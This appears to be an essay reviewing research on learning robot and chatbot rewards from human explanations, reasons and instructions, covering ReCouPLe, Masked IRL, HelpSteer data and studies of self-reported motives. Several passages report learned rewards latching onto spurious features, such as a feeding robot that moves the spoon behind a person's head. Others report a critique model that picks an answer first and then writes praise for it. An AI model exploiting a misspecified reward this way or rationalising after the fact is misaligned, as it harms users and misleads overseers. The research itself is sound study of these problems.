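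The program learns its rules from human criticism. Suppose the robot waits while someone drowns, and a human judge says that it should have rescued them because they were drowning. The program adds the rule "drowning → rescue" if it was missing, and ranks it above the rules that the robot had just followed. The judge's one sentence supplies both a reason and its rank, whereas learning a weight might have taken many comparisons.

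Rules also suit some reasons that weights handle badly. The walker who has promised that on Fridays their daughter's wishes decide the route can have a rule for Fridays that outranks "quiet → take it", and it will go on outranking it however pleasant the quiet becomes. (This captures only part of the promise, because the rule outranks quiet without excluding it.)

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis, describes the first working version and shows its drawbacks. In the dilemma on the bridge, the rule-based robot saved everyone who was drowning, but it always went straight to the rescue and pushed the other person into the water on the way. A comparison robot trained with numerical rewards learned that there was time to wait for the bridge to clear, and it saved everyone without pushing anybody in.

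Dargasz argues that the comparison robot had only learned a quirk of one simulation, in which people took long enough to drown, and that a robot in the real world should not rely on that. The argument is reasonable when nobody knows how long the person has. But a human who could see that there was plenty of time would wait, and the rule-based robot cannot use that information unless someone adds "there is time to wait" as a condition. It also cannot make small trade-offs. Once any moral rule applies, it ignores the delivery, so it will not take a slightly longer route to a rescue to drop off its package, even when the person in the water is in no danger. Dargasz accepts that this is sometimes too strict and suggests ranking practical reasons alongside moral ones.

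Baum and colleagues' learning step can also infer too much from one remark. It ranks the judge's reason above every rule the robot was following at that moment, including rules unrelated to the complaint. If one of those rules later conflicts with the new one, the new one will already rank higher, although no judge ever considered that conflict.

For recovering people's reasons, the more serious problem is that the program accepts whatever the judge says as true. It has no counterpart to the 0.8 and 0.2, so a reason that merely sounds good becomes a rule as firmly as a true one. Baum and colleagues leave open what to do when a judge's criticisms contradict each other, and in the thesis the judge was a program with fixed rules. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) keeps the combination of reasons, default rules and priorities, and allows the judge to be a human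 overseer, a committee of experts or another system of norms.

These systems also learn from normative reasons, which the judge gives the robot, whereas a walker explaining their own route reports a motivating reason and could be mistaken about it. A rule learner could store "quiet → take it" from the walker's report, but it would need a model of the speaker to estimate how reliable the report is.

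## Simulated experiments in which correct explanations are supplied

Even if the walker knows their real reason and always states it truthfully, a learning system still has to connect the word "quiet" to something it can measure about a path, and then base the reward on that rather than on shade. Two recent methods for training robots, ReCouPLe and Masked IRL, try to do this. Their tests were mainly in simulation and used sentences written to match a known reward function, so the results show how much an explanation can help when it is correct.

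### Accurate predictions from the wrong feature

Shade is a spurious feature if the walker cares only about quiet, because it accompanies the path they prefer but isn't why they prefer it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of how such features affect rewards learned from comparisons. They chose three simulated robot tasks with known rewards, fitted a reward model to about 52,000 comparisons, and trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

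| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving it further back brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward tracked how far back the spoon was instead of its distance from the mouth. This made no difference on new comparisons of similar attempts, but a robot searching for the highest reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, removing the irrelevant features from the model's input greatly improved performance. An explanation could have the same effect if it identified which features to ignore.

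Correlated features can make a learned reward less accurate even if they don't always occur together. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used chatbot answers scored separately for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated preferences from a reward that gave the two scores weights of 1/4 and 3/4. They then tested the learned reward on pairs in which the scores tended to move in opposite directions. Its accuracy was 64.5% when the scores were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On pairs like those in training, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have detected the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for their rationales and collecting comparisons in which researchers deliberately vary particular features.

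Choosing better comparisons can help even without explanations. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), a simulated agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. If the recordings show it walking straight to the goal and stopping, a program learning the reward can mistake still water for the goal. The paper's program selects the recordings whose ranking would give it the most information about the reward. On a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, although the evidence across all six tasks was fairly weak. Such a program can only select from the recordings it has, so if the agent never stops away from the goal, no selection will separate still water from the goal.

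The problem persists in the reward models used to train chatbots. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models and found that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Some newer models also gave correct answers lower scores for being long, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an earlier preference for length.

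### How ReCouPLe uses a reason

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes ReCouPLe, a method that learns from comparisons that come with a short reason. Its lead author, Minjune Hwang, is not the Minyoung Hwang who led the work on Masked IRL. In the paper's example, someone wants a robot to pick up a box big enough for toys, and every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. A preference for red is consistent with the person's choices, but not with their stated reason, "because it picks up the large box".

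A neural network turns each trajectory τ, a recording of the robot's states and actions, into a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$. A language model, which the training leaves unchanged, turns the description of the task into a list θ of the same length and the reason into another list ψ. The reward is $\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. ReCouPLe then splits the trajectory's list into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

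$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}, \qquad r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta, \qquad r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$$

The two partial rewards $r_{\parallel}$ and $r_{\perp}$ add up to the whole reward. Training minimises three losses. If the person preferred trajectory A to trajectory B, the reason loss is

$$L_{\text{reason}} = -\log \frac{\exp(r_{\parallel}(A))}{\exp(r_{\parallel}(A)) + \exp(r_{\parallel}(B))}$$

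This is the usual Bradley–Terry fit, except that the part along the reason has to explain the preference by itself. A consistency loss keeps the rest of the reward from explaining it too. In the equality version of ReCouPLe, this loss is

$$L_{\text{eq}} = \left(r_{\perp}(A) - r_{\perp}(B)\right)^2$$

A looser inequality version only pushes the difference in $r_{\parallel}$ to be larger than the difference in $r_{\perp}$, and adds an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the whole reward. The third loss penalizes $r_{\parallel}$ when it makes up more than a set share of the reward's total size. Without this penalty, $r_{\parallel}$, the part along the reason, could account for the whole reward, including aspects of the task that the reason doesn't mention.

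Suppose the walker prefers the park by 2 and says "because it's quiet". An ordinary fit has a loss of 0.13 whether all of that difference lies along "quiet" or only half of it does. Under ReCouPLe, the reason loss is 0.31 and the equality loss is 1 when half the difference lies along "quiet". They fall to 0.13 and 0 when all of it does, so training moves the preference toward "quiet".

Labelling a direction "quiet" does not guarantee that the network measures quiet along it. The network learns what to encode there from the same walks, so if every quiet path is shaded, it could encode shade instead without increasing any of the losses. A second task with the same reason but a different coincidence helps. Suppose the quiet road to the shops is the sunny one, and the walker again chooses it "because it's quiet". A preference for shade now predicts the wrong choice on one of the two trips. The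 network could still distinguish the trips and use shade for one and sun for the other, but quiet is a simpler rule that works for both.

### Swapping the colours

Minjune Hwang and colleagues built this kind of variety into their main test. A simulated robot arm faces two cubes and has to pick up, place, push or pull the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and blue for placing and pushing. Each task had 1,000 comparisons between a trajectory that handled the larger cube and one that handled the smaller. The label always favoured the larger cube, and the reason given was always that "the cube is larger". The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each learned reward still favoured the right trajectory. The results below are for models trained on picking and placing.

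| Method | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons, each task learned separately | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| No reasons, both tasks learned together | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Reasons added as a second thing to predict | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality version | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| ReCouPLe, equality version | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The score for picking rose from 0.54 to 0.82, where guessing would score 0.50. That rise slightly overstates what the reasons contributed, because the 0.54 model saw only one task. The fairer comparison is with the model that learned both tasks without reasons, and the gain over its score of 0.60 is still large.

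The third row is a baseline the researchers adapted from an earlier method, Pragmatic Feature Preferences. It trains the network to rank trajectories along the reason's direction but leaves the rest of the reward free to depend on colour. It performed only slightly better than using no reasons. When the researchers removed the consistency loss from ReCouPLe, its average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 0.87 to 0.73, so most of the benefit came from stopping the rest of the reward from explaining the choice. The strict equality version suited this test because only size was supposed to matter.

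With all four tasks in training, the equality version of ReCouPLe scored 0.86 on pulling, below the 0.91 scored by both the baseline that also used reasons and the model without reasons. On picking, its lead over the model without reasons narrowed, with scores of 0.77 and 0.71. Each figure averages three training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

Reasons made a bigger difference when the robot worked from camera images. Without them, accuracy on picking fell to 0.17 after the swap, far below chance, because the reward depended on the colour. The equality version scored 0.71 when trained on two tasks and 0.96 when trained on four.

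Other tests varied the reasons. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases, such as "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised the equality version's accuracy on picking from 0.82 to 0.87, even though some of the paraphrases mentioned the cube's colour. With reasons on only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was still 0.78. This matters in practice because explaining a choice takes more effort than making it. Doubling the number of comparisons raised ReCouPLe's score to 0.91, but raised that of the joint model without reasons to only 0.69.

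A reward that passes the colour test could still depend on another spurious feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They proved that scores on a fixed set of examples cannot distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. ReCouPLe has some protection against this because a reason specifies the feature to use, while a length penalty specifies only one to avoid. Minjune Hwang and colleagues also trained robots on the learned rewards. When the colours were swapped, these robots succeeded more often than robots trained on the baselines' rewards, which is better evidence than accuracy alone.

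### A new task, and where the reasons came from

Reasons can also carry over between tasks. In a second simulated test, ReCouPLe learned from three tasks: pushing a puck to a goal, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and carrying it past a wall. The researchers then tested the reward on picking up and placing the puck with no wall, a task for which it had seen no comparisons. The model without reasons ranked 55% of the pairs correctly, close to guessing, while the equality version ranked only 66% correctly and the inequality version 63%. ReCouPLe did worse than the model without reasons on one of the training tasks, pushing past a wall, where its two versions scored 84% and 82%, compared with 89%.

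In these tasks different comparisons had different reasons, such as "lifts puck cleanly" or "finishes at goal spot". A program chose them. The true reward was a weighted sum of components, so the program could calculate how much each component $j$ had favoured the preferred trajectory A over B:

$$\Delta_j = w_j\left(f_j(A) - f_j(B)\right), \qquad P(\text{reason } j) = \frac{\exp(\Delta_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\Delta_k)}$$

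Suppose A gained 2 for its grip and 1 for its lift, but lost 2 because it finished further from the goal. The program would give the grip as the reason 72% of the time, the lift 27%, and its distance from the goal 1%. The simulated speaker therefore usually mentions the factor that mattered most, sometimes a lesser one, and rarely one that counted against the choice. Minjune Hwang and colleagues defend this as more realistic than a speaker who always gives the main factor.

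It is more realistic in that respect, but the program reads its reasons off the true reward, so the experiment excludes the possibility that people misunderstand their own motives or prefer a reason that sounds good. In the cube test, even occasional errors were impossible because the true reason was the only one available. These experiments show that a true reason can greatly reduce a learned reward's dependence on a spurious feature. They provide no evidence about whether people's reasons are true, and the researchers list the assumption that reasons are reliable as a limitation.

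Like Baum and colleagues' rule learner, ReCouPLe has no model of the speaker, so a false reason would affect the reward as much as a true one. But ReCouPLe can learn when only some of the comparisons come with reasons, so an engineer could leave out doubtful reasons.

### How Masked IRL uses an instruction

Masked IRL learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The robot's job is to carry a mug of coffee across a table, near a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the scene at each moment, including the positions of the robot's hand, the laptop and the person. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This list of marks, $m$, is the mask. Minyoung Hwang and colleagues then add a penalty to the usual maximum entropy fit:

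$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $s$ is a state in the demonstration, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state after the program has added a random amount to its $j$th number. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the demonstrations. If the mask marks a number as irrelevant, the reward shouldn't change when that number does, and the loss measures how much the reward changes.

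Suppose a language model is given the explanation "because it's quiet" and marks shade as irrelevant. The program can then calculate the reward for the park path without its trees. If quiet and shade each have a weight of 2, removing the shade changes the reward by 2, so the penalty is 2. If the weights are 4 and 0, the penalty is zero. The program creates the missing variation itself, so the walker never has to come across a quiet path in the sun. ReCouPLe must learn from examples what "larger" refers to, while Masked IRL relies on a language model to match words to quantities that engineers have already defined and labelled.

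In simulation, the researchers created 242 preferences by making each of five features attractive, unattractive or irrelevant, excluding the case where all five were irrelevant. The features included distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. Masked IRL worked well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. A model that received the same instructions but had no mask needed up to 4.7 times as much data to do equally well.

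An alternative to the penalty is to delete every number that the mask marks as irrelevant. This worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, because one wrong mark removes information that the reward depends on. A penalty tolerates wrong marks better because strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh it.

### "Stay away"

People often leave out part of what they mean. For example, someone might guide a robot's arm around a laptop, passing close to a person, and say only "Stay away". The movement and the words are each ambiguous, but the only simple explanation that fits both is that the robot should stay away from the laptop.

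| Possible preference | Fits the movement | Fits "Stay away" |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the person | Yes | No |
| Move in a curve | Yes | No |
| Stay away from the laptop | Yes | Yes |
| Stay away from the table | No | Yes |
| Stay away from the person | No | Yes |

Masked IRL gives a language model the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks it to complete the instruction in a way that explains why the demonstration differs from the shortest path. In tests with simple preferences, each about one object, the model's answers included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how this affected the masks. Precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the model marked.

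| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous ("Stay away") | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Completed by the language model | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Completing the instructions removed many false marks, but slightly more of the relevant numbers went unmarked. Masked IRL with completed instructions matched the true preference 21.4% more often than the unmasked model did with ambiguous ones. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of completions, and a robot in a home would not know which round that was.

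Masked IRL also worked with a real robot arm. Two experts moved the arm by hand to give 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. On preferences not used in training, the shortfall between the trajectories chosen by the learned reward and the best available was 44.8% smaller than the unmasked model's, or 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. The demonstrations were human and imperfect, but the researchers told the experts which preference to demonstrate, so this test did not examine whether people can describe their own preferences either.

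### Instructions and explanations

The prompt that Masked IRL sends to its language model labels the person's words the "user's explanation of the demonstration". "Stay away from the laptop" does explain why the arm took a longer path, but it is an instruction that gives no reason for keeping the distance. The person may fear a spill, or may be reading the screen and not want the arm in the way. Only the first reason disappears if the mug is empty, and only the second disappears if someone replaces the laptop with a switched-off phone.

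The reason in ReCouPLe's cube test has a similar limit. Every method received a task description that already specified "the larger cube" as the one to handle, so "the cube is larger" explains why one trajectory was better at the task, but not why anyone wanted the larger cube. Someone who wanted it to hold more toys might prefer a small cube with thin walls to a large one with thick walls, and the robot could not infer that from the instruction or the reason.

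A system that uses only instructions, however, is safer from mistakes about motives, because people can know that they want the robot to avoid the laptop and be wrong about why. Its disadvantage is that an instruction may no longer apply when the situation changes.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from the same laboratory as Masked IRL, presents FLEX, a system that tries to recover some of the missing reason. It takes a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", which conveys both what to avoid and why. A language model adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to cover other electronics, and removes features that no longer matter. In simulated scenarios that required only broadening, FLEX scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best), while the other methods scored between 0.59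 and 0.72. But the language model guesses the wider purpose from common sense, and the researchers report that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. They also had their 12 human participants work from assigned preferences.

Another difficulty is that people may not mention everything they care about. Masked IRL trains the reward to ignore whatever the instruction doesn't make relevant, and the equality version of ReCouPLe allows nothing outside the stated reason to affect a comparison. This is reasonable when a program writes the sentences from the true reward, but a person who says "keep the cup upright" may also care about the laptop without mentioning it.

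The demonstration may not help. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and so passes the laptop at varying distances. They extend the noisily rational model by giving each feature $i$ its own level of attention $\beta_i$:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

If $\beta_i$ is zero, the weight $\theta_i$ has no effect on behaviour, so a person who cares about the laptop but isn't attending to it moves just like someone who doesn't care about it. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person it is uncertain about them, and asks for new demonstrations that take those features into account.

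## Experiments in which people explain themselves to a learning system

The sentences used to train ReCouPLe came from templates and a program. When people write their own feedback, they leave things out, mix praise with advice, and sometimes get annoyed with the learner. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, kept all of this in their data and still inferred a reward from it. Most later experiments follow their design, in which the researchers tell people what to want and then check whether the system can infer it.

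### Free feedback in a collecting game

The researchers recruited 208 people online and put them in pairs. One player, the learner, had eight seconds a round to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the other player, the teacher, could see the points, and after each of ten rounds the teacher could type anything they liked. An object's colour decided whether it gained or lost points, and its shape decided how many. The researchers used 36 versions of this rule, including one in which pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points.

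The teacher praised or criticised what the learner had just done in 63% of rounds ("Keep it up excellent"), described what was valuable in 34% ("The light-blue squares are high valued"), and said what the learner should have done in only 6% ("Top left would have been better"). Descriptions come closest to stated reasons, because they give the property that makes an object worth collecting.

From each message, a program extracts a sentiment score ζ, for how positive the words are, and a list $f$ of the features that the message is about. It then assumes that

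$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

where $w$ holds the worth of each combination of colour and shape. Fitting $w$ to the messages is ordinary linear regression, in a Bayesian form that starts with every weight at 0 with a variance of 25 and gives the noise a variance of 0.5. The remark about light-blue squares has a sentiment of +13 and concerns one feature, so the estimate for those squares rises from 0 to 13 × 25 / (25 + 0.5), or 12.7. That is more than any object could be worth, because the sentiment score measures how warmly the teacher wrote and not how many points they saw.

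Praise is harder to use because the program spreads the credit over everything the learner has collected. Suppose the learner has collected two light-blue squares and a pink triangle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores +17. The program puts the squares at 19.7 and the triangle at 9.8, even if the triangle lost points.

Sumers and colleagues built three learners. The literal one works as described above. The pragmatic one also assumes that a bare mention such as "pink circles" is praise and that features the teacher doesn't mention are worth little. The third is a neural network trained on the earlier conversations to predict the reward directly. Another 148 people then taught the three learners live.

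| Learner | Average share of the best possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The pragmatic program came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own scores. Its assumptions helped most with descriptions. When the researchers gave the programs only descriptions, drawn from many teachers, and tested them on 100 new levels, the pragmatic program scored 58.2% and the literal one 40.6%. The pragmatic program scored 50.4% with only praise and criticism, and 31.7% with only instructions. In this task, descriptions of what was good about an object taught it more than praise for doing well.

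As in Lin and colleagues' flight game, the researchers supplied the preferences, so the teachers had no motives of their own to misjudge.

### Asking which features mattered

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, applied the assumption about unmentioned features to comparisons. In their main task, a person compares two mushrooms that can differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The person says which mushroom is better, which of the two is better on each feature, and, in their own words, which features mattered. The program minimises

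$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{choice}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}$$

Both terms are Bradley–Terry fits, one to the choices between whole mushrooms and the other to the answers about single features. The parameter β sets the balance between them, and a value of 0.5 worked best.

The program uses the description to generate extra comparisons. It treats every feature the person left out as irrelevant to that choice, swaps the values of one or more of these features between the two mushrooms, and records the same preference for the altered pair. If the person mentions one feature and the mushrooms differ in the other five, one sentence yields 2⁵ − 1 = 31 new comparisons.

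The walker's remark "because it's quiet" could lead the program to a false conclusion. The program would swap the two routes' shade values and record that the walker prefers a quiet, sunny 14-minute path to a noisy, shaded 10-minute street. If quiet has a weight of 4 and shade 0, these routes are worth −3 and −5, and the invented comparison is right. If both weights are 2, the routes are worth −5 and −3, and the walker would usually take the street. In that case the program has learned a false preference because the walker didn't mention shade, even though the remark was true. Peng and colleagues chose the more cautious of two versions of the method, which swaps only the values that appear in the pair and doesn't treat the feature as irrelevant everywhere, but that precaution doesn't prevent this error.

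They first tried the method on real language by reusing descriptions from Lin and colleagues' flight game. They used GPT-4 to mark which features each description mentioned. For 20 sets of preferences, the method reached an accurate reward with fewer examples than learning from comparisons alone required.

For the mushroom experiment, the researchers split 36 people into three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also judged each feature, and the third did both and wrote descriptions. Each person answered 30 questions, five for each of six reward functions that the researchers had written. Participants were shown the formula for a mushroom's "tastiness" and learned to calculate it. The researchers then measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the mushroom that the formula ranked highest. Answers from the group that wrote descriptions produced the most accurate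 rewards, and the advantage was largest when few features affected the reward. The method's assumption that unmentioned features are irrelevant is also safest in those cases, since if only smell affects the reward, all the other features really are irrelevant.

Explaining did not seem to take people much extra effort. The group that judged every feature took longer than the group that only compared mushrooms, and found it harder to describe their preferences. A third group, which judged every feature and also wrote descriptions, did not differ significantly from the comparison group on either measure. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing important features is more natural than judging all of them. But the third group did both, so they had strictly more to do than the group that only judged features. Chance differences between groups of 12 may be the better explanation.

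### When the robot says what it is unsure about

Later work changed how a program uses a reason and who supplies it. ReCouPLe uses a consistency loss to keep features the person didn't mention from explaining a choice, and it does this without inventing new comparisons. Merker and colleagues ran a user study with a real robot arm to test its requests for new demonstrations. People gave more informative demonstrations after being told which feature was unclear than after getting no guidance or watching what the robot had learned to do.

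Giving another demonstration takes more effort from someone who has already struggled to show the robot what they want, so in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) the robot shows the person two movements and asks which one they prefer. The robot sorts the features into well taught, unclear and irrelevant. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and discards its estimates for the unclear ones because they would mislead it. It then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should be most informative, and these movements tend to differ in the unclear feature. It also tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks them to focus on that.

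In simulation, this corrected starting belief improved the learned reward by 13.0% after five questions, compared with a standard method that treated the demonstrations as reliable. The researchers then tested the idea with 12 people, who taught a simulated arm to carry coffee across a table. Each person tried all four combinations of starting belief (corrected or uncorrected) and question type (with or without an explanation). In each combination, they answered ten questions about a task where the unclear feature was the laptop and ten about a task where it was the distance to a person.

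| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The corrected belief improves the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations improve the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations make the questions easier to answer | Supported (p = 0.002) |
| Explanations make the purpose of the questions clearer | Supported (p = 0.026) |
| Explanations help people express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = 0.113) |
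| People prefer to have explanations | Not supported (p = 0.231) |

Alone, the corrected belief and the explanation each raised the learned reward by about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the gains across participants. Together, they raised it by 5.8 times that standard deviation. Explanations also reduced the workload people reported from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

The failure of the last hypothesis is not strong evidence that people are indifferent to explanations, because the study had only 12 participants and on average they ranked the two conditions with explanations above the two without. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features themselves. The simulations suggest their concerns were justified. When only one feature was unclear, the reward learned with explanations improved over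 the first few questions and then got worse, because answers about the laptop alone contain no information about how to trade it off against the other features.

The experiment tested the robot's questions but not its ability to identify which feature was unclear, because a simulated person gave the initial demonstrations and the researchers told the robot which feature to ask about. The robot also did all the explaining, while the participants only clicked on A or B.

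That is sensible for teaching a robot, but it is a problem for anyone looking for motives. In Dietrich and List's terms, asking someone to think about the laptop makes it salient. A person who had never thought about the laptop might still pick the movement that stays further from it, and the robot would record a preference that played no part in the original demonstration. This couldn't show up in the study because the researchers had told everyone to keep the arm away from the laptop.

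### Written justifications for chatbot comparisons

People who compare chatbot answers for a living come closer to reporting their own judgements. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, three to five annotators judged each of 40,476 pairs of answers and justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. The more than 6,400 annotators could search the internet but not consult a language model. The team kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three disagreed widely. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many cases in which people reached different verdicts because they had different priorities.

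*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes the dataset's predecessor, used a language model to check what the annotators' justifications mentioned. It found that 90.1% mentioned qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy. Earlier research had found that style and sycophancy substantially influence people's judgements. The paper attributes the low rates for these two to its instructions, which told annotators to focus on substance. But the figures would be the same if style still swayed the annotators and they had only learned from the instructions not to mention it.

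The standard reward models that Zhilin Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 use only the preference scores. Other researchers have since tested whether the justifications add anything, using generative reward models, language models that write a critique of two answers and then pick one. Training these models on labels alone rewards any critique that ends in the right choice, even though a guess would be right half the time.

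Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, ran the cleanest comparison. (The lead author is Binghai Wang, not Zhilin.) They broke each justification into separate points, had the model list its own reasons in order of importance, and used another language model to match the two lists. The reward for a critique is

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}$$

where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. $R_{\text{reasons}}$ is the average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early. Suppose the annotator made four points and the model lists three reasons, of which the first and third match. Precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the other, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the second and third match instead, it is 0.29.

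The comparison model had the same training, except that its reward did not depend on the reasons. The next table gives these results alongside those of two other teams, whose methods differ. Each team used its own benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Labels only | Labels and human reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Binghai Wang and colleagues, smaller model | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Binghai Wang and colleagues, larger model | 80.3% | 84.6% |
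| Zongqi Wang and colleagues | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Li and colleagues, smaller model | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Li and colleagues, larger model | 67.4% | 70.3% |

Training on labels alone also made the models' reasons less like people's. Before training, a model recovered about 25% of the annotators' points. It recovered 21% after training on labels alone and 37% after training on both labels and reasons. Training on labels alone also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%, which suggests that the model often chose an answer first and then generated praise for it. On creative writing judged by different annotators, training with reasons improved agreement much less, from 24% to 25%.

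In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a bonus for critiques that resembled the human one. They also trained a second model to predict that bonus for comparisons without justifications. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the full method, but its seven benchmark scores average 63.4%, so the gain over labels alone is about two points rather than three.

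Even that gain may depend on the setting. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the method on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human critiques. It scored 0.3 points higher than training on labels alone with one model and 0.2 points lower with another. A method that, like Binghai Wang's, rewards agreement with human reasons did not beat training on labels alone, although it could use only the 12,000 comparisons with critiques.

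Li and colleagues did about three points better with a method that uses the critiques to learn to write a checklist for each comparison. The method rewards a critique for each checklist item it covers correctly and penalizes it for items it misses or gets wrong. Performance rose when the number of human critiques increased from zero to 12,000 and the labels stayed the same. But a much stronger language model had turned each human critique into a checklist, so more critiques also meant more help from that model. A fairer test would include checklists that the stronger model wrote without seeing any human critique.

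The results make it likely that justifications contain useful information beyond the labels, but how much of it the reward model learns depends heavily on the method. These comparisons may also understate the value of asking for reasons. Binghai Wang and colleagues note that having to justify a choice makes annotators more careful, and a model trained only on the labels benefits from that care too.

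### What a high score means

The game, mushroom and coffee studies measure success as agreement with a reward that the researchers wrote. This is a fair test of whether a preference can be put into words and converted back into numbers, but it provides little evidence about motives. Participants who picked a green mushroom did so because the formula favoured green, so a model that infers that they like green mushrooms gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about them.

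The annotators made their own judgments, but the tests compare the models with the annotators' verdicts, their written explanations, or other benchmarks. The explanations also mostly give normative reasons. For example, "Response A is over the word limit" gives a reason against response A whether or not it influenced the annotator.

A model can do well on verdicts and written reasons and still be wrong about people's motives. If walkers who care only about shade all say they chose a path "because it's quiet", a model that learns "quiet" from them will match both their stated reasons and their past choices. Its mistake will show only when a quiet path without shade opens and the walkers don't take it.

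RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Binghai Wang and colleagues' test, separates features that usually go together, since in some of its pairs the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. An English-language reward model that Zhilin Wang and colleagues trained on scores alone was right 92.1% of the time when the better answer was the longer or more formatted one, and 71.1% of the time when the worse answer was. Training with human reasons raised overall scores on RM-Bench by two to three points. But the benchmark's correct answers reflect what ought to decide the comparison. If the annotators had preferred longer answers for their length, a model that learned this would have scored lower.

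## Whether reasons given after a choice match what drove it

Checking a stated reason requires evidence about the motive that doesn't come from the person's own account. Psychologists have planted an influence to see whether people mention it, and have secretly swapped the option people chose for another to see whether they defend a choice they didn't make. They have also used long runs of choices to infer how much weight people give each factor, much as IRL does, and compared those weights with the ones people report. People seem bad at explaining themselves in the first two kinds of study, but fairly good at it in the third.

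### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against trusting stated reasons in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair nearly four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

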